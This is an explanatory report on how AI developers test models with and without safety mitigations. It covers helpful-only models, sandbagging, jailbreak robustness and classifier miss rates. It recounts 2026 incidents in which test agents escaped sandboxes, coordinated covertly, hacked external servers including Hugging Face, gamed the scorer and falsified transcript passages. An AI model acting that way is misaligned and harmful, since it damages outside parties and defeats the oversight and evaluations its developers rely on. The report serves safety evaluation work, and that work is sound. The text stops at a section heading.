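# Reporting AI risk evaluations before and after safety mitigations

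## What is measured before and after mitigations

Before a company releases a large AI model, its staff usually test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. The company also tries to make such help hard to get by training the model to refuse certain requests, adding filters and monitoring how customers use it. These measures are called mitigations, though company policies often call them "safeguards". Testers can run a test with the mitigations removed or in place, and the results may differ a great deal.

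A pre-mitigation figure comes from a test with stated mitigations removed or switched off. It estimates what the model could do for someone who got past them. A post-mitigation figure comes from a test with the release mitigations in place, and it estimates what users can get from the system as released. Neither figure measures risk, although safety reports often present them as if they did.

### Capability, propensity and risk

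*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model may be able to explain a dangerous chemical synthesis but refuse nearly every time someone asks. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A correct answer is good evidence of competence, but a missing or wrong answer is much weaker evidence against it, because the model may have refused or the tester may have prompted it badly. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make, through prompting, tools or further training, to draw out everything a model can do.

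Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, wrote the difference down as two curves. For a capability they use a standard model from psychological testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

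P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Success is now likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u (A scales the peak to 1). In one of the paper's examples, a system chooses between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. Both overcautious and reckless systems miss the middle offer, which has the highest expected value. The paper does not model refusal, but success plausibly depends on it in the same way, since a model can refuse so little that it helps with weapons or so much that it turns away chemistry students.

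Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that existing propensity tests often confuse propensity with capability or with refusal mechanisms. They wrote easy questions so that a wrong choice would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities have the reverse problem and must remove refusals before they can treat a low score as a lack of skill.

Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in a given setting, and the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) uses the word in this sense (GPAI is general-purpose AI). According to the European Commission, developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the Code's safety chapter applies only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. Signatories estimate how probable and how severe a harm is, and may express the estimate as a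 score, a matrix or a probability distribution. They must examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, as an example of a propensity. The Code's third group of risk sources is affordances, which are features of the model's set-up and surroundings: the tools it can reach, the number of people who use it, how the developer releases it, and how easily an attacker could remove its mitigations.

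A capability finding can fall well short of a risk estimate. For OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in 2023, red teamers (experts who probe a system as an attacker would) asked both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines about unconventional weapons. In some cases, GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours. But the red teamers did not set out to assess how likely anyone was to use the model this way, and OpenAI noted that building a weapon also requires materials and laboratory equipment that are often hard to get.

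### Where mitigations act

Developers apply mitigations at several stages, from training to monitoring after release, so that if one fails, another may still work. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Whether a tester can turn off a mitigation depends on the stage at which it is applied.

| Mitigation | Where it acts | What a test without it requires |
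|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | On the text from which the model learns | New or further training; there is no switch |
| Refusal training | In the model's weights, the numbers that training sets | A different version of the model; there is no switch |
| Input and output classifiers | Around the model, on each request and each answer | The developer switches them off |
| Monitoring and account bans | On the service, across a user's requests | The developer exempts the testers' accounts |
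| Restricted access | At sign-up or release | Nothing; the testers already have access |
| Security of the weights | On the developer's computers | Nothing; it does not affect the model's answers |

GPT-4 had most of these. OpenAI cut inappropriate erotic text from the training data, trained the model to refuse requests for illicit advice, and monitored use partly with classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly sent forbidden requests. The Code lists further options, such as initially giving only vetted users access to a model.

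A refusal from the model and a block from a classifier can look alike to the user. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts both as refusal because the user gets a non-informative response either way. Testers have to treat them differently, because they can switch off classifiers by changing settings, whereas refusal training has changed the model itself.

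The usual solution is a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained or altered so that it hardly ever refuses. The prefix "pre-" is slightly misleading, because this model may not be an earlier version of the released one. Bowen and colleagues point out that when developers train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, no earlier version without mitigations exists, so someone has to build one for the test. They ask that this model refuse nothing and be at least about as capable as the released model on uncontroversial subjects. The second condition guards against a model that scores low on dangerous chemistry only because the alteration made it worse at chemistry in general.

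A pre-mitigation figure can already include the effect of filtering the training data. If a developer removes dangerous material before training, the model may never acquire the knowledge, and even a helpful-only version will score low. The Code's wording is more careful because it refers to the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", which allows for some to remain. Readers can conclude little from a pre-mitigation figure without a list of the mitigations the testers switched off.

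### One request in three tests

One of the sample prompts in OpenAI's card is a request for a way to make a dangerous chemical at home, explained in terms a non-expert could follow. OpenAI withheld the chemical's name. Suppose a tester sends this request to three versions of one model.

The helpful-only model answers, and a chemist or another model with a marking guide scores its capability by checking whether the procedure is correct and complete. The score can be low, as GPT-4's answers on weapons were often too vague to use or contained errors, and longer answers had more errors. Because the model is not refusing, a bad answer is evidence of a limit in its capability, at least for that amount of elicitation.

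When a refusal-trained model declines a dangerous request, the tester counts the response toward the refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests that a system declines. The compliance rate is the share that it answers with real assistance. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have given a working procedure. If the tester counts it as a wrong answer in an accuracy score, a model that knows chemistry well will appear to know little about it.

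In the full system, a classifier may block the request before it reaches the model or block the model's answer. The test records a block in either case. A careful tester also records which layer produced it, because a system that depends on one classifier is more fragile than one in which the model would have refused anyway. The test captures little of the effect of monitoring, which relies on patterns across many requests. A compliance rate based on single questions therefore leaves out any protection that the threat of a ban provides.

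Bowen and colleagues tried to measure both quantities for four commercial models, without access to any helpful-only version. To measure capability, they used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on weapons-relevant chemistry that are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To measure compliance, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests closer to what a real attacker might send, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and scored the replies with an automated grader. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. Either test alone would have missed that the two models had similar knowledge but behaved very differently.

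The numbers are rough. With 39 requests, one reply changes the compliance rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. The multiple-choice score is a lower bound on what a version without mitigations could do, and recognising the right option is easier than writing a procedure. The models are from 2024, so the result is useful for its method and not as a guide to current systems.

### Access levels

The mitigations an attacker faces depend on how they access the model. Someone who uses a chat window or an API (the interface through which other programs send requests) faces all the safeguards around the released model. A fine-tuning service lets customers train the model further on their own examples, which can weaken its refusals. Companies typically screen these examples, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers easily evaded the screening.

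Users who download a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where there is no account to ban and no classifier unless they install one. They can also undo the model's refusals with more training. Theft of the weights has the same consequences, which may be worse if the company keeps a helpful-only model for research, because the thief could take that version. Staff inside the company may also work with versions that lack some of the release mitigations. A post-mitigation figure for a chat product is a poor guide to any of these cases, and the pre-mitigation figure is closer.

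The effect of a developer's mitigations also depends on what other models are available. The Code exempts a developer from its security commitment if at least one model with downloadable weights is already more capable, presumably because a thief would gain little. In November 2025 the International AI Safety Report estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed ones by less than a year. If that estimate is right, a closed model's mitigations are the main obstacle to a given capability only for a limited time.

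### Inherent and residual risk

Auditors, banks and safety engineers have long made a similar comparison between inherent risk, which is the risk before accounting for controls, and residual risk, which is the risk that remains with controls in place. A warehouse full of solvent has a high inherent risk of fire. Sprinklers and a smoking ban lower the residual risk without making the solvent less flammable.

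A pre-mitigation figure is evidence about inherent risk, and a post-mitigation figure is evidence about residual risk, but neither figure measures risk directly. For example, a score of 70% on a chemistry test does not mean a 70% chance of harm. To estimate risk from the score, an analyst also has to estimate how many people might try to cause harm, what else they would need and how much damage they could do.

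Even when the compliance rate per request is low, a person who keeps trying can have a high chance of eventually getting an answer. According to the International AI Safety Report, sophisticated attackers in tests of resistance to malicious attacks got past mitigations about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only about 7% per attempt would produce that result, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly one half. Independence is a simplification, because attackers learn from failure.

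The Code comes close to the risk managers' distinction between inherent and residual risk. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office how the risk with mitigations in place compares with the risk when the model is fully elicited. They must also leave a safety margin, because weak elicitation leads them to underestimate the inherent risk, and they underestimate the residual risk if someone later circumvents or disables the mitigations.

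### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was an early published attempt to compare versions of one model with different levels of safety mitigation. "GPT-4-early" was trained to follow instructions and had few safety mitigations. "GPT-4-launch" was the release version, with further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI left out the base model, which had only learned to predict text, because the outside experts found it hard to use.

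The comparison consists mainly of paired answers to the same prompts. For instance, GPT-4-early answers the request for the dangerous chemical, while GPT-4-launch apologises and declines. OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked these examples, so they show that the mitigations changed some answers but not how often.

The card's best-known percentages compare GPT-4 with the previous model, GPT-3.5, rather than with GPT-4 before mitigations. OpenAI reported that it had cut the tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content by 82%, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the baseline is GPT-3.5. On a public set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These differences combine the effect of mitigations with the effects of everything else that changed between the two models.

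GPT-4-early was not a helpful-only model either, since OpenAI observed that it refused some innocuous requests and hedged too much. The early versions were also sometimes less capable than the final one. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, did not have access to the final model or permission to fine-tune. The final model had improvements, including a longer context, that were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. A weak result on an early version could therefore understate what the launch model would do without its mitigations.

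OpenAI's later documents made the comparison more formal. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) applied a rule from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, that the company could deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below. Bowen and colleagues found detailed results for pre- and post-mitigation versions of o1 on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

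## Measuring a model with its mitigations removed

In April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks that includes a short specification for pre-mitigation tests. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each area OpenAI wants to estimate how much an attacker could get out of the model it plans to release. Its testers use a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", run it at its most capable settings, and give it the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). They then compare the results with a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which the company requires stronger mitigations.

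### A model that does not refuse

The release version often refuses too much for this purpose, so OpenAI allows for a separate helpful-only model. A developer can train one alongside the release version, leaving out the refusal examples, or train the finished model further until it stops refusing. Further training is cheaper but may damage the model's skills. Bowen and colleagues looked for such damage in Llama 3, Meta's family of downloadable models. In versions fine-tuned to be helpful-only, refusals fell sharply while scores on the multiple-choice chemistry questions held steady. But a multiple-choice test would miss any loss of skill at writing long procedures.

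Testers also have to check for refusals on the dangerous test itself, because a model that answers everything in ordinary use may still refuse a question about pathogens. Suppose a model refuses a share r of the questions, gets a share p of the others right, and the marker counts every refusal as a wrong answer. Then:

score = (1 − r) × p

With p = 70% and r = 20%, the score is 56%. If the threshold is 60%, the model falls below it only because of its refusals. Leaving out the refused questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model probably refused the most dangerous ones, and its score on the milder questions may not accurately predict how it would score on those.

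Long tasks are harder to check for refusals. A model can work for an hour and then decline to take the last step, which an automated marker may record as a failure, so someone has to read the transcripts. OpenAI does not give a figure for "negligible", and readers need the refusal rate on each test to judge how far to trust a low score.

### Elicitation and the threshold

OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects real attackers to achieve, so how hard testers work to elicit a model's abilities depends on the level of access. If the company plans to release a model's weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could. If it later releases the weights of a model it had offered only through a chat window, or opens a fine-tuning service for it, the old result may no longer apply and the new release needs its own assessment. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional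 safety measures for models derived from one that stayed below the threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

Thresholds are described in words, so someone has to decide how test results, which are usually numbers, relate to them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry describes a model that gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. No automated test measures this directly. In its biology tests, OpenAI instead asks the model for sensitive information about each stage of making and using a weapon. The company decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold.

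The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies and red-teaming by experts. The group weighs everything available, including how sound the tests were, so two committees could interpret the same score differently, particularly when it is close to the threshold.

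### Why the figure is a lower bound

OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do. The weights stay the same after release, but people outside the company keep finding better prompts and scaffolds, and some of them have more time than the testers had.

Bowen and colleagues respond to critics who think this problem limits the value of capability tests, because current methods may miss much of what a model can do. They say policymakers should treat the results as lower bounds and keep a conservative safety margin. That is sensible, but the results don't show how wide the margin should be. Retesting old models with new tools would give some idea, since the rise in their scores would show how much the first tests missed. OpenAI says it follows new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

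Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would lower the figure further. Under OpenAI's definition, a model must be able to respond to a test in a way that differs significantly from its behaviour in real use, and must tend to do so. Removing refusals doesn't solve this, because a helpful-only model could answer every question, pass the check for refusals and still give deliberately wrong answers. Refusals are visible in the transcript, but these answers would look like ignorance. More elicitation, such as better prompts and tools, reduces ordinary underperformance but may not close the gap for a sandbagging model, which would be working against the testers.

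OpenAI suggests that testers either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on the score the model would have reached had it tried. They might base that bound on the model's performance in neighbouring subjects or on the scores of earlier models of similar size on the same test. OpenAI lists sandbagging among its "Research Categories", which need more work or don't cause severe harm by themselves. Bowen and colleagues concede that capability tests may be of little use for judging the risks from a model that deceives its testers.

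### What "no mitigations" leaves in place

When a developer has trained skill and refusal together, the helpful-only model may differ from the released one in more than its refusals. If a developer filtered texts out of the training data, it could undo this by training the model on them, but that would create a more dangerous model than the one it plans to release. Testing that model would estimate what someone with the weights and the missing texts could achieve, which is a realistic concern for a model that anyone can download but much less so for one behind an API.

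Companies have also used vague terms for what they removed. Bowen and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for weapons-related abilities in a "low-refusal" version without explaining how often that version refused. Meta's CyberSecEval 3, a 2024 set of cybersecurity tests, included models run "without guardrails" that still refused requests. A low score in such a test could come from weak skills or from the remaining refusals.

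Cyber risk analysts have had a similar argument about inherent risk, which is usually defined as the risk in the absence of controls. Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method for quantifying cyber risk, has criticised this definition because no such state exists to assess. Read literally, it would require an analyst to imagine a bank with no passwords, locks or staff vetting, and to invent most of the details before estimating its losses. The objection also applies to AI. The choice of training text, the secured weights and the isolated computers used for testing all lower a model's risk, and a test can still be valid when controls like a locked laboratory door stay in place.

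Developers should name exactly which mitigations the testers removed, instead of treating the tested model as having no controls. Readers then know which set-up the pre-mitigation figure describes and can compare it with another. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) comes close to this standard. Anthropic explains that it ran the tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring, but that the models kept their safety training and were not helpful-only versions. OpenAI (2026) was vaguer when it first described its own tests that month, writing that its models had "reduced cyber refusals", which could mean anything from a slightly altered model to one that never refuses.

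Naming the removed mitigations answers the objection for a single model, but it doesn't make figures from different developers comparable, because one company may switch off only its classifiers while another also removes refusal training.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that description on July 21, 2026, when it disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cyber abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To estimate the models' maximum ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no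 direct internet access.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model using tools to work on its own task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices.

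According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not find evidence linking its own agents to it until July 20.

Poor containment was a large part of the cause, and OpenAI had received warnings. Agents in training runs had started leaving messages for one another by May 12, and some had gained unintended internet access by May 26, around the time an internal team noticed such activity. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on duty advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and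 agents were back on the internet the next day. Some of the early escapes happened in training, so the decision to remove mitigations for a capability test can't explain the whole incident. OpenAI's training runs also often lack the mitigations that protect its products.

The missing mitigations still made a difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model attacked computers outside its task could fall to less than 1% of its baseline when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's coding product, which encourage it to stay within bounds. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. METR did not check OpenAI's report of these results.

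Testers couldn't have kept all these mitigations in place, because OpenAI's classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe and interfered with the test. The standing instructions might be compatible with a capability test, but OpenAI does not report how they changed the models' scores on the legitimate tasks. If the change was small, future testers could keep the instructions.

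Monitoring is the clearest example of a mitigation that OpenAI didn't need to leave out. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the monitors OpenAI uses to read models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. It estimates that OpenAI's current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change the model's answers, so a test of maximum ability can include one, and its absence here was a failure in how OpenAI ran the test.

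Strong elicitation also added to the danger. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. During earlier training, OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded models for getting around the limits of their environment, and a test designed to elicit a model's full capabilities can also bring out that behavior.

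The incident also showed that a pre-mitigation figure is a lower bound only if the testers rule out cheating. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without completing it. Many kept looking for other ways to cheat because they expected the scorer to check their methods. METR understood that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Their scores would then have overstated their skill at the intended task.

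METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The difference is hard to interpret because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and describes those agents as often unreliable.

### The Anthropic and AISI tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six, a Claude model had gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Four runs with Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage, extracting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke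 into one company's application, but stopped after it identified the target as real.

The main fault in this case was poor containment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the test machines online, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic believes that the mitigations on its released models would have blocked the attacks, so removing them contributed, but it could have run the same test safely on machines that were actually offline. The models' safety training was still in place and did not prevent the attacks, so keeping refusals in a model is no substitute for a sealed environment, especially when the task is to attack something.

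Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the training meant to make models act as their developers intend. That description fits the research model better than it fits Opus 4.7. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the written reasoning eventually included the correct conclusion that the system was real, but none stopped for that reason. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not part of a controlled comparison. It was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account on July 30.

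The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in tests it ran after OpenAI's disclosure. It found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 attempts with several models, or about 8%. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives the dates as July 25 to 28 and explains that AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' classifiers for both models.

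The most serious incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which states that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

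Lagonsin reports that AISI deliberately allowed internet access as one of its permissive conditions, along with disabled filters. AISI would need matching runs with the classifiers on to work out how many of the 19 actions the classifiers would have stopped. Connecting the agents to the live internet did more to expose outsiders than disabling the filters, because the same models on a closed network would have had no real people to target. Realistic tests may sometimes need such a connection, but then someone has to watch the agents as they work and be able to cut them off.

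METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes more than pre-mitigation tests, and it doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs because there is no total number of runs to compare it with.

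### Containment rules since July 2026

OpenAI had anticipated part of the problem, warning in its 2025 Framework that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Its new, much more specific rules require high-risk model code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, including through other services, although some may use a controlled cache of web content for specific tasks. OpenAI requires the second layer because the July agents got out through a service it had provided for installing software.

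OpenAI now also requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the training or evaluation unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. OpenAI is also developing tools to stop a whole class of evaluations at once.

These rules take time and money. OpenAI paused some training after the incident, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it published its account on August 26. The company also allows affected models to restart only with limits on prompts and networks. Limits on prompts could lower a model's scores in a capability test, so a developer that uses them should report them with the scores.

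Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its contractors' systems more rigorously. It also thinks a clearer prompt might have prevented some of the harm, because it had never told the models which systems were off limits. Clarifying the prompt would be easy but may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even when they had written in some of their reasoning that doing so was probably outside the task.

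In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A developer can keep adding barriers, but a cyber test is meant to find out how well a model can get past them, and testers have to choose the level of containment before they know.

### The objection from operational risk

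Before these incidents, Bowen and colleagues had considered a related objection, that a company may increase its security risks if it creates a dangerous helpful-only model solely for a pre-mitigation report. They replied that robust security practices and restricted access to the model could deal with this.

The 2026 incidents strengthen the objection for tests in which models use tools. Restricted access keeps unauthorised people away from a model, but in these incidents authorised staff started the tests and the model then reached systems outside the test environment. Testers therefore also need to strictly limit what the model can reach and monitor it so that they can stop it quickly. OpenAI failed to do this in July despite its large security staff, and a small outside tester may find it harder.

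The incidents provide less evidence about helpful-only models in particular. Anthropic's models were not helpful-only, and the accounts of AISI's tests mention disabled classifiers rather than altered models. OpenAI's models had reduced refusals, but OpenAI attributes much of their behaviour to impossible tasks and to training that rewarded cheating. No one has published a comparison showing that a helpful-only version is more likely to leave its sandbox than the refusing version of the same model. Such a comparison would be worth running in a properly sealed environment.

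Giving up pre-mitigation tests would not remove the danger, because a capable model can also escape during training or internal use, as OpenAI's agents did in May. Without the tests, the company would know less about what an escaped model could do. The objection is also weak for tests in which a model only answers written questions. A helpful-only model that answers chemistry questions without tools or a network connection cannot attack another company's servers, so the main security concern is still that someone might steal it.

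## Measuring a model with its mitigations in place

The result of a post-mitigation test depends on how hard the tester tries to get past the mitigations. The same system may refuse every plainly worded request, fail against a specialist within a day, and still stop most amateurs because they give up or lose their accounts. Evaluators use several measures to cover these cases, and the more realistic ones take longer and need more assumptions.

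### Compliance with plain requests

The easiest measure to take is the compliance rate on dangerous requests that the tester hasn't tried to disguise. It shows whether the mitigations work against a careless user. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that some systems answered certain malicious requests even without any attack.

The rate depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI built its main test set around conversations that its existing models had not handled well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It ran these tests without its system-level safeguards, so the scores describe the refusal-trained model and not the whole product.

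A test that uses only plain requests misses people who reword a request after a refusal. UK AISI cautions that even compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

### Compliance under attack

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get past a system's mitigations. The simplest way to test for jailbreaks is to run a fixed collection of attacks and count how many the model refuses. OpenAI had other AI models write such a collection for biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, which helps show whether the tested model learned to resist attacks in general or only the ones it had seen.

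Fixed collections of attacks make newer models look better than older ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's system card, the attacker models wrote the fixed collection to break earlier models. If the 59% comes from that collection, the comparison probably overstates the improvement.

In a more demanding test, the attacker read each reply and adjusted over several turns, which is closer to what a persistent person would do. OpenAI gave the attacker n attempts and counted the model as robust only if it avoided unsafe assistance in all of them. OpenAI again left out its production classifiers, which it believes make jailbreaks much harder.

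Neither kind of test measures how long an attack took to develop, so an attack with a 10% success rate could have taken ten minutes or a month.

### Hours and dollars

UK AISI measures the effort needed to defeat a system's safeguards as the time an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert defeated the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second took a new attack and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

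By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and UK AISI often found it much easier to get other kinds of malicious request past a model's safeguards. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Across models in a public attack competition, scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, attributes gains in robustness to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers.

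The Decoder reports that AISI more recently took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the updated safeguards held up. The earlier seven-hour figure comes from a different subject area, so the two figures don't show that safeguards got weaker.

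These hours are hard to translate into the effort a real attacker would need. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. Its testers have also had help that no customer gets. For a test of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them helpful-only models and access to its monitors' written reasoning, and switched off some mitigations and enforcement. But the hours only cover discovery, and once someone shares a jailbreak, other people can copy it with almost no effort. Automation could also make human hours a poor measure of the effort required. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

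*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) instead estimates what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI used one automated toolkit to send several hundred thousand prompts to four models. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every subject tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

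Using the same toolkit on all four models makes them comparable, but the prices apply only to low-effort attackers who use that toolkit. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

### Classifier misses and account bans

To measure how well a full system works, testers also need the classifier's miss rate, the share of dangerous exchanges that it lets through. They can't safely multiply this by the model's own compliance rate, because the two kinds of failure may be related. If the model answers 10% of attack requests and the classifier misses 5%, then 0.5% of requests get through when the failures are unrelated. But if the model answers every request that the classifier misses, 5% get through. UK AISI has found some reason for concern here, since a capable model may be easier to attack when a weaker model is monitoring it. Testers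 can avoid the problem by attacking the whole system at once, or by measuring the classifier only on requests that the model has already answered.

The time until monitoring stops an account is even closer to what a real attacker would experience, but it is hard to test because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) suggests splitting the work between two teams. In the main test, the developer tells the red team when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team sets the penalty by estimating how long it would take to get a new account past the service's identity checks. Experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't try.

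Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer and report no measured ban times. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and don't fully cover access controls or monitoring after release. Readers therefore have little evidence of how long an attacker's account would last before being banned.

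### False refusals

A system can reach a compliance rate of zero by refusing everything. To rule this out, developers also need to report how often the system refuses legitimate requests.

Even a low rate of wrongful blocks can affect many people, because nearly all requests are legitimate. Suppose a service receives 10 million biology requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95 of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would then block about 50,000 legitimate requests a day, and only about one in 500 blocked requests would be dangerous. Staff who reviewed blocked requests to decide which accounts to ban would mostly be reading messages from students and scientists.

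The GovAI report recommends that companies publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts alongside robustness results for each major way they offer the model. A single figure per model may hide large differences. OpenAI is more conservative with accounts it considers higher-risk, so a tester with an ordinary account may see more compliance and fewer false refusals than a flagged user would. In its system card, OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and reports that Astra did better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A chart like this lets readers check whether a company reduced compliance with harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind.

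### From a rate per request to a risk per attacker

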